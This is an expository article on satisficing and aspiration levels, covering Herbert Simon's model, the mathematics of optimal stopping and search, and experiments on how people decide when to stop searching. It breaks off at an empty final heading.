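# Satisficing and aspiration levels in people and organizations

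## What are satisficing and aspiration levels?

To satisfice is to look for an option that meets a set standard and stop once you find one. The standard is called the aspiration level, and it marks the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. Writers usually contrast satisficing with maximizing, which means choosing the available option with the highest value after accounting for any time, effort or money spent on searching and calculating. For example, a person looking for a flat satisfices by renting the first two-bedroom flat under a certain price, but would maximize by viewing every flat in the city and taking the best one.

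The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an American political scientist by training who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organizations make decisions. He set it out in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, without naming it. He introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 article about how an organism with very limited mental powers could choose well enough to stay alive. "Aspiration level" is an older term, which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace to the psychologists Tamara Dembo, who used the German *Anspruchsniveau* in 1931, and Kurt Lewin, who brought it into English in 1935. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have used both terms since, often to mean different things.

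### Simon's model

Economists of the 1950s usually described a decision-maker as someone who knows every option and its consequences, ranks all the consequences on one scale and calculates which option is best. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could, perform such computations in choices of any complexity. His doubts went back to a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. Two agencies ran the playgrounds and quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and supervision of play. According to the textbooks, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each. They couldn't, because nobody could measure the return and the two administrators had incompatible ideas of what a playground was for.

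Simon's replacement starts by simplifying the value that people place on outcomes. In the standard theory, the pay-off *V(s)* from an outcome *s* can take any value. Simon let it take only two, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. (A third value suits games, where a player can win, draw or lose.) His example was a person selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory.

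The decision maker then looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and for an option whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. Such an option guarantees a satisfactory result, so the decision maker doesn't need to estimate probabilities or compare satisfactory options.

An economist will object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, and that a pay-off function which scores both as 1 misdescribes the seller. Simon had two replies. First, offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so the seller never gets to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. Second, extra money may matter much less to the seller past a certain point, in which case a single step from 0 to 1 roughly approximates a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. These replies describe rather different people, and much of the later confusion about satisficing comes from that difference.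 The seller who gets offers one at a time may want the $25,000 very much but have no way of picking it, whereas the seller with the flattening curve hardly cares about the extra money.

The simplification saves work. In linear programming, a method of planning under numerical limits, finding a plan that meets every limit is a separate computation from finding the best such plan. A planner who only needs the pay-off to exceed a fixed amount can treat that requirement as one more limit and accept the first plan that meets them all. Simon tried this out on chess, where he estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100. This was a rough trial on two positions, reported in a footnote, but the reduction is so large that the roughness hardly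 matters.

Simon assumed that people who examine options one after another choose the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate, for example, plays it without worrying about whether another exists. The choice therefore depends on the order in which options are examined. Simon admitted that nobody had a theory of this order for chess, whereas in a house sale the market determines it.

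Simon then extended the model to choices with several pay-offs. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, but have no common unit for them. Each pay-off therefore gets its own minimum, and a job is satisfactory only if *V<sub>i</sub>(s)* ≥ *k<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*, where *k<sub>i</sub>* is the aspiration level for the *i*-th pay-off. The job seeker never has to decide how much extra salary would make up for a worse climate, but a job that just misses the minimum on climate fails however well it pays. Simon applied the same method to groups, letting each component stand for one member's pay-off. People can also combine aspiration levels with maximizing. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of machine-learning engineers who maximize a classifier's accuracy while setting aspiration levels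 for its running time and its rate of false positives.

### How aspirations move

Nothing so far ensures that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. The seller may never see an offer of $15,000, or may see ten in a morning. Simon dealt with both problems by letting the aspiration level change over a series of choices. The level rises when people find satisfactory options easily, until few options qualify, and falls when they have difficulty, until something does. Simon called this "a vague principle" and did not specify a formula. He took the idea of changing aspirations from psychology, where Lewin and others had studied it experimentally.

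People can also adjust by widening or narrowing the set of options they consider. A seller with no acceptable offers can advertise in the next town instead of cutting the price. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it adjusts its options relative to its standard. He had seen friends and students do something similar when given a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not compute. They balked at choosing from the list and tried to invent safer options. This matters for any claim that a standard has stayed fixed, because someone whose standard has not moved in years may be working harder and harder to meet it.

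Simon also thought that upward and downward adjustments probably differ. In one such asymmetry, called ratcheting, a target rises more after a success than it falls after an equal failure.

Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, find no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change. Even summaries of Simon's own model differ on this. Artinger and colleagues reduce it to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an alternative meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, change the level and search again. In that version, the level changes only after a failed search, so nothing would raise it. Under Simon's 1955 principle, it can rise or fall. Choosing either version partly assumes an answer to whether success can raise aspirations, which is a reason to settle that question by observation.

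### Four meanings of one word

Some authors use "satisficing" for any decision that does not optimize. Others reserve the term for decisions that involve an aspiration level, but they use that level in four different ways.

In Simon's example of a house sale, satisficing serves only as a rule for stopping the search. The seller may well prefer more money to less, and he takes the highest offer if several acceptable ones arrive together.

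Other economists build the threshold into the preference itself, so that everything above it is equally good. A seller with this preference has no reason to choose $25,000 over $16,000, even when offered both. When outcomes depend on chance, however, the same seller maximizes the probability of a satisfactory outcome, because the pay-off has only two values. Artinger and colleagues point out that Karl Borch's 1968 model of a decision maker who minimizes the probability of bankruptcy has this form. Someone with this preference would rather have a 99.9 percent chance of success than a 99 percent chance and, if effort is free, will keep working to get it. Artinger and colleagues find the flat preference itself counterintuitive. They describe an alternative by Diecidue and van de Ven, who keep an ordinary utility function, add a bonus in proportion to the probability of reaching the aspiration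 level and subtract a penalty in proportion to the probability of missing it. In that model, more is always better, with a jump in value at the aspiration level.

An aspiration level can also guide effort. One stated openly as a number, such as a sales budget or a daily income, is a target. A taxi driver who goes home after earning a certain sum is using a target to decide how long to work, and need not have any alternatives to search through.

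People also judge results against aspiration levels. In prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. The reference point may be an aspiration level. Above it, value keeps rising but less and less steeply, so a person who uses the level this way still wants more after passing it.

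Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for another. For example, a manager who calls 8 percent growth a success because the plan was 6 percent has a reference point, but she might still accept 10 percent and keep working for it.

### Risk and uncertainty

Whether satisficing is a sensible way to choose depends on what the decision maker can know. Under risk, she knows the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all of these in advance. Leonard Savage, who worked out the axioms of subjective expected utility theory, held that his theory did not apply to planning a picnic, his example of uncertainty. Artinger and colleagues distinguish two further cases. Under ambiguity, a person can list the options and outcomes but not the probabilities. An intractable problem is fully defined, but no person or computer can work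 through it. The standard example is chess, which has roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games.

The objection to satisficing under risk is that a best option exists and can be computed, so a person who settles for a satisfactory one will sometimes do worse and never do better. Search costs weaken this objection, because stopping early can then be the best policy. Simon himself derived the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price for a seller who knows the distribution of offers. But this defends satisficing as a form of maximizing. Giarlotta and Petralia make the general point that including computation costs in the utility function restores the standard maximization problem. Simon had anticipated this argument and replied that people generally don't know these costs. Artinger and colleagues also describe a regress, which they take from the economist John Conlisk, in which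 working out how much calculation is worthwhile is itself a calculation that takes effort.

Under uncertainty there is no computable best option to fall short of. Researchers can still compare rules with one another, by running them on cases that played no part in fitting them. Artinger and colleagues explain the results with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

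Bias is the systematic error of a rule whose form does not match the world. Variance is the error from tuning a rule to a limited sample, when another sample would have led to different settings. A simple threshold rule has little to tune, so its variance is low, and in a suitable environment its bias may be no worse than that of a complicated model. Many marketers, for instance, predict that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was within a certain number of days. Using data from three industries, Wübben and von Wangenheim found in 2008 that this rule predicted as well as or better than a sophisticated statistical model, although they had set out to show that the model was better.

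This supports simple rules, but it supports satisficing less than it may appear to. Many of the tests involve predicting purchases, school dropout rates or property prices, and the threshold applies to a clue about the answer, whereas a person who settles for a good enough house applies it to the house itself. Gigerenzer and his collaborators, who favour such rules, ran many of the comparisons. The marketing result counts for more because the researchers behind it expected the opposite. The advantage also depends on scarce data, because with a larger sample a model can use more parameters before variance becomes a problem. Simon said in 1978 that one can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach dominates the other in general.

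### What can happen to a standard

When a person or firm meets an aspiration level, the level may stay the same. In that case, the seller who got $15,000 within a day asks no more for the next house of the same kind. Only success can test whether the level stays the same, because a level that hasn't been met has had no reason to rise.

Another possibility is that the level rises with success. Simon's principle predicts this wherever satisfactory options are easy to find. But a higher standard makes them harder to find, so the level may stop rising well short of the best attainable result.

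The remaining possibility is that the person ends up choosing what a maximizer would have chosen. This can happen in two ways. The threshold may rise until only the best attainable option meets it, while the person still takes the first option that qualifies. Simon allowed for this in his Nobel lecture, where he conjectured, without proof, that in long-run equilibrium choice with adapting aspirations might be equivalent to optimal choice once search costs are taken into account. Or the decision rule itself may change. A shopkeeper who used to accept any supplier below a certain price, but now collects quotes from every supplier and takes the lowest, has stopped satisficing.

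While conditions stay the same, an observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether a shopkeeper compares quotes or has a standard that has risen to match the best price. But if a cheaper supplier enters the market, the shopkeeper who compares quotes switches, while the one with the standard is still satisfied and has no reason to look. If the cheapest supplier goes out of business, the first shopkeeper moves to the next cheapest at once, while the second turns down every supplier until her standard falls.

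## When is stopping at "good enough" the optimal policy?

Accepting the first offer above a threshold may be a seller's best policy. Each further offer takes time or money to find, and the best one may not be good enough to make up for finding them all. In the simplest case, a searcher who wants the highest value after accounting for the time and money spent searching should use a fixed threshold, like the one in Simon's house sale. Economists call this threshold the reservation value or, for a buyer, the reservation price.

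### One more draw

Suppose that offers come one at a time, each drawn independently from a distribution the seller knows, and that she pays *c* for each draw. She holds an offer of *x*. The next offer, *X*, may be better, and if it isn't she still has *x*, so another draw adds *E*[max(*X* − *x*, 0)] on average. This gain shrinks as *x* rises. The reservation value *R* is the offer at which the gain just equals the cost:

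*E*[max(*X* − *R*, 0)] = *c*

She should draw again if she holds less than *R* and stop otherwise. She only has to look one draw ahead, because if a draw isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later, when she will hold an offer at least as good. It makes no difference whether old offers stay open, because a searcher whose situation hasn't changed never goes back to an offer she refused, as McMillan and Rothschild (1994) point out in *Search*. They also show that *R* equals the average result of the whole search, net of costs.

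For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain over *R* from one more draw is (1 − *R*)²/2. Setting this equal to the cost per draw, *c*, gives *R* = 1 − √(2*c*). At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the seller should accept the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five is that high, so she needs five draws on average. The offer she accepts averages 0.9 and the draws cost her 0.1 on average, so she nets 0.8, which equals *R*. If the cost falls to 0.005 per draw, *R* rises to 0.9 and the search takes ten draws on average.

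No offer in this example exceeds 1, so the threshold can't either. Exponentially distributed offers are mostly small but have no upper limit. If they average 1, the expected gain over *R* is *e*<sup>−*R*</sup>, and *R* = ln(1/*c*).

| Cost per draw | Uniform offers: threshold | Average draws | Exponential offers: threshold | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 3.91 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 5.30 | 200 |
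| 0.0005 | 0.97 | 32 | 7.60 | 2,000 |

With exponential offers, each halving of the cost per draw raises the threshold by 0.69, without limit. The seller still spends an average of 1 on search, because she makes proportionally more draws. No optimal rule exists if very large offers are common enough to make the average offer infinite, because one more draw is then always worth its cost and a seller who follows the calculation never sells.

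The threshold depends on the spread of the offers as well as their average. If they lie between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but at a cost of 0.02 the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.61 because there is less to gain by waiting. Impatience also lowers the threshold, since it makes a later offer worth less today.

George Stigler, who introduced search theory to economics in 1961, modeled buyers as deciding in advance how many sellers to ask and then taking the best price. This earns less here than stopping at a threshold, though it looks more like maximizing. When offers are uniformly distributed and cost 0.02 each, the best number to fix in advance is six, which nets 0.74 on average, compared with 0.80 for the threshold rule. The fixed number does worse because the seller pays for all six offers even if the first is 0.99. Asking several at once can still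 be better when answers are slow. The fixed threshold became the standard result, which *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers* (Bajoori and Wirtz, 2022) traces to a 1970 paper by the economist John McCall.

### Deadlines

Simon had solved a related problem six years before Stigler, in the appendix to his 1955 article. In his version, offers for the house cost the seller nothing but arrive day by day, and she sets an acceptance price each day. Simon showed that the best acceptance price equals the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets all her later acceptance prices optimally. He calculated it by assuming a final day on which the house is certain to sell and working backward from that day.

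Suppose a seller receives one offer a day, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and must accept the last one if she has rejected the rest. With one offer still to come, she should accept today's if it is at least 0.5, the average value of the last offer. With two to come, the next offer will exceed 0.5 half the time and average 0.75 when it does. Otherwise she rejects it and takes the last offer, which averages 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.625 on average, so she should accept today's offer if it is at least that much. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.695 with three offers to come and 0.742 with four.

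Her acceptance price thus falls from 0.742 to 0.5 over four days, although she learns nothing and wants the same thing throughout. She could have written out the whole schedule before the first offer came. An observer might still mistake the decline for aspiration adaptation, in which each disappointing day would lower her standard.

### Options that differ

So far the seller could not choose which offer came next. Simon lacked a theory of the order in which people examine options, and *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) supplied one for a searcher who knows how her options differ. The options are described as closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of prizes, and she can keep only one prize. Each box's reservation price is, as before, the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She opens the box with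 the highest reservation price first, then the next highest, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

The resulting order can differ from a ranking by expected value. In Weitzman's example, an organization can develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, alpha on its own is worth 55.5 on average and omega only 19.7. Yet the organization should start with omega, because a plan that does so is worth 56.3 on average, against 55.9 for one that starts with alpha. Weitzman's formula gives the same order, with reservation prices of 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha.

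The difference between the plans is small, but the reason for it applies generally. If omega succeeds, the organization saves the cost of developing alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Outcomes below the reservation price therefore don't affect the order, but a chance of a very good outcome does. Without discounting, a box that costs 1 to open and is certain to hold 10 has a reservation price of 9. A box that also costs 1 but has a 0.1 probability of holding 100, and otherwise holds nothing, has a reservation price of 90, although both boxes offer an expected net gain of 9. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a searcher gains nothing useful by opening the safer box first because she will go on to open the riskier one whatever she finds.

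Weitzman's searcher becomes less demanding as she searches, because she opens the most promising boxes first. The rule assumes that she learns nothing about one box by opening another, that she can always return to an earlier prize, and that she has no deadline. Weitzman warned that it "does not readily generalize" when such assumptions fail.

### Learning what is out there

All these rules require the searcher to know the distribution of offers. The economist Michael Rothschild thought this "a very poor assumption". In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974), he studied a buyer who starts with beliefs about prices and revises them by Bayes' rule after each quote. Such a buyer generally becomes more willing to accept high prices as the search goes on, because each high quote is evidence that prices are high everywhere. After some finite number of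 quotes, a buyer who is still searching will accept any price.

This resembles Simon's principle that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, except that the buyer's preferences never change. Good news raises the threshold. Suppose each offer costs a seller 0.02 to obtain, and she holds out for 0.8 because she believes that offers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. She then gets an offer of 1.2, which she had thought impossible, and concludes that offers are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Her threshold rises to 1.72, so she rejects the 1.2, even though it is 50% more than she would have accepted before.

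When a buyer learns about prices as she searches, her best policy can be to accept a high price but refuse a lower one, so she has no threshold. Harstad and Postlewaite (1979), in *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning*, restate an example of Rothschild's in which prices can be 1, 2 or 3 and a quote costs 0.01. The buyer believes that either every shop charges 3, or 99 percent of shops charge 1 and the rest charge 2. If she is quoted 3, she buys, because every other shop must charge 3 too. If she is quoted 2, she keeps searching, because she now knows that nearly every other shop charges 1.

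Rothschild proved that the threshold is still optimal under one convenient form of belief, the Dirichlet prior, in which seeing one price doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Harstad and Postlewaite found that even then it may not be optimal if the buyer can also choose how much to buy. The exceptions may be unusual in practice. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, even when the options differ as they do in Weitzman's problem.

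### The 37 percent rule

The secretary problem, the best-known stopping problem, has a much stranger objective. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. She can rank the applicants she has seen but knows nothing else about their quality. She succeeds only if she hires the best applicant, so the second best is worth no more to her than the worst.

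With many applicants, the employer's best policy is to reject the first 37 percent and then hire the first one who is better than everyone before. Suppose she rejects the first fraction *x*. She hires the best applicant if that person comes later and no one in between is better than everyone in the rejected group. The probability of this is approximately *x* ln(1/*x*), which is highest at *x* = 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Her probability of success is then also about 37 percent. In another 37 percent of cases, the best applicant is in the rejected group, so nobody afterwards qualifies and she ends up with whoever comes last.

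The rule's aspiration level is the best of the early applicants, and its pay-off has two values, like Simon's. But the pay-off is 1 only if the employer hires the best applicant of all, so the rule is a poor model of settling for something good enough. It also works badly for an employer who cares about quality. With 100 applicants whose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, rejecting the first 37 gives an average quality of 0.80 for the person hired, while rejecting only the first nine gives 0.905. If the employer could see each applicant's quality and knew its distribution, Simon's method of working backward would give an average of about 0.98.

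### What holds the threshold in place

The seller with a reservation value is a maximizer, even though she stops at "good enough". She would take any better offer that cost nothing to find, and she sets her threshold only by what further search costs and what she expects it to bring. If a website cuts the cost of finding an offer from 0.02 to 0.005, she starts refusing offers of 0.85 that she would have accepted before. A satisficer in Simon's sense has no such reason to raise her standard when search gets cheaper, though she may raise it later if satisfactory offers become easy to find. Rothschild proved that lower search costs make a buyer choosier even if she doesn't know the distribution of prices, whatever she believes about it.

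The models take the spread of offers as given, but sellers may set their prices with the searcher's threshold in mind. McMillan and Rothschild describe an argument by the economist Peter Diamond from 1971. A product costs every shop $1 and is worth $2 to every buyer, and each visit to a shop costs the buyer a fixed amount. If the cheapest shop charges less than $2, it can raise its price by a little less than the cost of a visit without losing customers, because going elsewhere would cost a buyer more than she could save. So every shop ends up charging $2. Cutting the cost of a visit from ten cents to one cent doesn't change that price, so buyers still have no reason to look around. Cheaper search makes buyers choosier only where offers differ.

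### Who does the calculation?

Simon didn't think his own appendix described real sellers. He wrote that a seller needs "virtually complete information" about the offers likely on every future day to set the right acceptance price, though she needs almost none to use that price once she has it. He expected an ordinary seller to show "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She would pick a price at which she was sure she could eventually sell, start by asking for much more, and adjust her acceptance price as she watched the offers, without calculating any probabilities, until she accepted one.

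Suppose offers are uniform between 0 and 1 and each costs the seller *c* = 0.02. If she accepts the first offer that reaches a threshold *x*, she nets (1 + *x*)/2 − *c*/(1 − *x*) on average. The optimal threshold is 0.8, which nets 0.80. She loses little by aiming rather low, since a threshold of 0.7 nets 0.78 and one of 0.6 nets 0.75. Aiming too high is much worse. At 0.95 she needs twenty offers on average and nets only 0.575, and if she believes that offers run up to 1 when they stop at 0.75, she can wait forever for an offer of 0.8. This is a reason to prefer Simon's seller, who watches the offers and adjusts, to one who calculates a threshold from false beliefs and sticks to it.

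These figures suggest that a seller who guesses at a threshold usually loses so little that she can stop there, which is one reply to Conlisk's regress of calculating how much to calculate. But she can't know that her guess is good enough without some idea of the offers and costs, which the analyst worked out for her in the example above. Simon instead left the calculation out, noting that a satisficer doesn't have to estimate the cost of more information explicitly because she stops when she finds something satisfactory. He also allowed that a rational process might adjust the aspiration level itself, as long as the theorist makes clear which level of decision the theory is about. This ends the regress by choice, but the satisficer still needs some way to set her standard.

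In 2017 the economist Charles Manski derived the standard for a decision maker who knows much less. She knows the lowest and highest pay-offs her options could have, *L* and *U*, but has no probabilities. She can choose at random for free, pay *K* to learn which option is best, or pay *k* to learn whether any option reaches an aspiration level she names, and then ask again with another level. Her regret is the gap between the best pay-off available and what she ends up with after costs. She commits at the start to the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.

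If she asks about aspiration levels, she should set each one halfway between the current bounds on the best pay-off. For example, if pay-offs lie between 0 and 100 and each question costs 10, she asks first about 50, then about 75 if the answer is yes or 25 if it is no. After three questions, she knows the best pay-off to within 12.5. Her worst-case regret is then 42.5 (30 for the questions plus the 12.5 she may have missed), so she should ask them unless learning the best option outright costs less than that. If each question costs only 1, she should ask up to six and can get within 1.6 of the best. She should choose at random if a question costs at least 50 and learning the best option costs at least 100.

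Manski's analysis makes precise Simon's vague principle that aspirations rise after success and fall after failure, and it doesn't require a known distribution. But its stopping rule differs from Simon's. A decision maker who learns that some option reaches 50 doesn't take it. She asks whether any reaches 75, and continues until further questions would lose her more than they could gain. The regress also remains, because Manski lowers her payoff for each question about her options but not for the work of deciding how many to ask. She also needs to know *L*, *U*, *k* and *K* and to accept worst-case regret as her criterion. Someone who cared about average results, and had some idea of the odds, would search differently.

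## Do people search until a threshold is met?

A person's final choices can't show whether she satisfices. Suppose a shopper always looks at jackets A, B and C in that order and buys the first one she finds good enough. If A and B are good enough and C is not, she buys A whenever the shop has it, B when A is missing, and C only if there is nothing else. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and always picks her favourite, would buy the same jackets. If the order of search varies, satisficing fits any set of purchases, because the shopper might find every jacket good enough and buy whichever she sees first. The economist Mark Dean makes both points in lecture slides for Columbia University. Caplin and Dean (2011) add in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that someone who chooses one option over another may not have known about the one she didn't choose.

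Researchers who have only people's final choices must guess the order in which they searched. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, describe an earlier survey analysis in which Sandorf and Campbell assumed that respondents read the options from left to right. They tried 944 possible satisficing rules and found that only a minority of respondents followed one. A different assumption about reading order could have changed that number.

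Data on how people search make satisficing testable. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions. First, a satisficer chooses the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at them all. Second, the value of the best option she has seen so far predicts whether she keeps searching.

### Recording changes of mind

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked students at New York University to choose among amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The researchers knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out. Each set held 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had three or seven operations. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35, and the instructions included a graph of their distribution.

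In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38 percent of the time and gave up 17 percent of the money they could have had. This failure rate ranged from 7 percent with ten simple options to 65 percent with forty complex ones.

In the main version, 76 students faced 1,066 sets of options and could change their selection whenever they liked. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes, and only the option selected at that moment counted for payment. Students didn't know the moment in advance, so they had an incentive to keep the best option they had found so far selected. Their clicks therefore record how their favourite changed as they searched.

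If a student works out one option fully before moving to the next, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the one before. For 68 of the 76 students, the clicks followed this pattern better than at least 95 percent of simulated random clickers did. The researchers then used these 68 to estimate a threshold *R* for each kind of set, assuming that a student holding an option worth *v* dollars stops with probability

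*P*(stop) = Φ(*v* − *R*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the threshold, half of the students stop, and two dollars above it nearly all do. The estimates leave out students who ended with the best option in the set, because they would have had nothing better to switch to even if they had gone on looking.

| Options in the set | Threshold, simple sums | Decisions it fits | Threshold, complex sums | Decisions it fits |
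|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 90% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 87% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | 82% | $10.84 | 78% |

A student who stopped or continued at random would fit the threshold half the time.

The students don't seem to have searched for a fixed time and taken the best option they had found, because those whose first selection was good stopped quickly, while those who switched most took much longer. It also seems unlikely that they checked every option but got some of the sums wrong. To explain their choices among forty simple options this way, Caplin and colleagues needed errors with a standard deviation of about $3.50, nearly as large as the average option's value. Even then, the simulated students missed the best of forty complex options only 44 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the real students, and they switched to worse options more often.

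The clicks also show the order of search, which Simon had no theory to explain in chess. About half of the students worked down the screen, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In another experiment that mixed easy and hard sums, students tended to try the easy ones first.

### Is it the optimal threshold?

A fixed threshold doesn't by itself show that the students were satisficing in Simon's sense, because the optimal reservation value is also fixed when the searcher knows the distribution. How the threshold varied is more informative. It was lower for complex sums, as the optimal threshold would be if those sums take more effort to check. But it was also higher in larger sets, although the optimal threshold doesn't depend on the number of options.

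In the ordinary version, the thresholds for simple sums were $10.05 with ten options, $11.73 with twenty and $16.38 with forty. For a student who cares only about average earnings, the $10.05 threshold is optimal if checking a sum costs her about 32 cents of effort, and the $16.38 threshold is optimal if it costs about 6 cents. But the sums were equally hard in all three cases, and the thresholds look more like guesses at the highest amount in the set, which averages about $12 with ten options, $14 with twenty and $17 with forty. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where people who don't know what is on offer have more to learn from a larger selection.

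Because the payment moment was random, clicks made late in a round were less likely to count, so an optimal searcher would have lowered her threshold as time passed. The researchers looked for contradictions, in which a student's stopping decisions implied that she preferred a smaller amount to a larger one. They found contradictions in 24 percent of comparisons when they assumed a fixed threshold and 32 percent when they assumed a declining one, so there was little sign of a decline. The students seem to have used a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings, which is how Simon saw satisficing.

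The method has some weaknesses. The estimates give all students the same threshold for a given kind of set, but six of the 68 fitted it less than half the time. The recording may also have changed how people searched. The average failure rate was 34 percent in the ordinary task, 40 percent with a two-minute limit and 44 percent when the payment moment was random. The rise from 40 to 44 percent would be expected if students saw less point in searching late in the round.

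### Watching people look

Looking at a packet on a shelf takes less effort than working out a sum. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, tracked people's eye movements while they chose noodles from pictures. In their model, as in Simon's job example, a product must be good enough on every attribute. The data strongly supported a satisficing stopping rule. The model was also better at predicting choices held back for testing than a standard logit model, in which shoppers trade attributes off against each other.

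The noodle buyers kept looking after they found a satisfactory packet, though. According to Sandorf and colleagues, they stopped seeking new products at that point but went on looking at ones they had already seen, perhaps to confirm that they had chosen well. Reaching the threshold ended their exploration some time before they made the choice. A researcher who counted every later glance as search would wrongly conclude that they had rejected a satisfactory product.

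A threshold rule fits less well under time pressure. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011), hungry people had three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 familiar snacks, according to a summary in IESE Insight. The best-fitting model was a hybrid in which the chance of stopping depends on both the time elapsed and the value of the best snack seen so far. A person with so little time has reason to stop even if nothing has met her standard.

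A later snack experiment is more direct evidence against satisficing. TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how people decide when they have so many choices*, a news report, cites researcher Ian Krajbich's finding that people chose the last snack they had looked at only about 45 percent of the time. They often went back and forth until one seemed sufficiently better than the next best. This rule also has a threshold, but it applies to the gap between two options. A person using it might quickly take a mediocre snack from a poor selection but hesitate much longer between two excellent ones, whereas a satisficer would take the first excellent one. Satisficing seems to describe people's choices better when examining an option takes work, as with the sums, than when they can compare many familiar things at a glance.

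### One step ahead

A searcher can also weigh costs and benefits without planning the whole search. In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) call their model of this directed cognition. At each point, the searcher estimates what the next piece of information would be worth if it were the last she could get. She looks wherever that gain, net of cost, is largest, and stops when no gain covers its cost.

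Looking one step ahead is optimal when all options come from the same known distribution, but it can go wrong when they differ, as Weitzman's boxes do. In the previous section's example, one box safely held 10 and the other had a 0.1 chance of holding 100. If the safe box holds 11 instead, a searcher who looks one step ahead expects to gain 10 from it and 9 from the risky box, after the opening cost of 1. She opens the safe box first and then the risky one, netting 17.9 on average. A full planner starts with the risky box and nets 18 on average.

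Gabaix and colleagues ran one experiment in which people spent money to get information and another in which they spent scarce time. Directed cognition, in which people look only one step ahead, matched behaviour better than fully rational search where the two made clearly different predictions. The results count against a fixed standard as the general rule, because people responded to the money or time each step required and to its likely benefits. They don't support the theory of optimal search either, though the example suggests that looking only one step ahead may work nearly as well.

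### Does practice help?

People who face the same kind of search repeatedly can learn to follow a rule close to the optimal one. In *Learning When to Stop Searching* (2020), Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had many people play a version of the secretary problem, in which they saw values one at a time and tried to stop at the highest. The values came from the same distribution in every game, so players could use what they had learned in earlier games. Earlier experiments with the classic problem, where one game reveals nothing useful about the values in the next, had found no learning. In this version, players' thresholds were close to optimal after only a few games. Models in which the threshold depends on the position in the sequence described their behaviour best.

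This doesn't mean that people always learn the best threshold with practice. The players had a clear objective, a stable distribution and many short rounds, whereas most people buy and sell few houses. Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, suggests that people in search experiments search too little partly because they get no negative feedback. Someone who stops too soon and gets a decent result has no reason to suspect that she could have done better.

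Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A linear threshold model for optimal stopping behavior*, studied searches in which people can't return to an option they have rejected. In such searches, the optimal threshold becomes less demanding over time, slowly at first and more steeply near the end. They found that a straight line describes people's thresholds better, and that this linear model also predicted behaviour in new environments.

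Lowering the acceptance threshold in a straight line can earn nearly as much as following the optimal schedule. Suppose the seller from the previous section, who gets one free offer a day, uniform between 0 and 1, has ten days to sell. Her optimal threshold starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.5 on the ninth day, since she must take any offer on the tenth. A straight line between the same two points is too low in the middle, at 0.675 on the fifth day when the optimum is 0.775. Yet it earns 0.853 on average, against 0.861 for the optimal schedule. Because switching would gain her less than 1 percent, she would have little reason to change her thresholds with experience.

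### When the threshold moves

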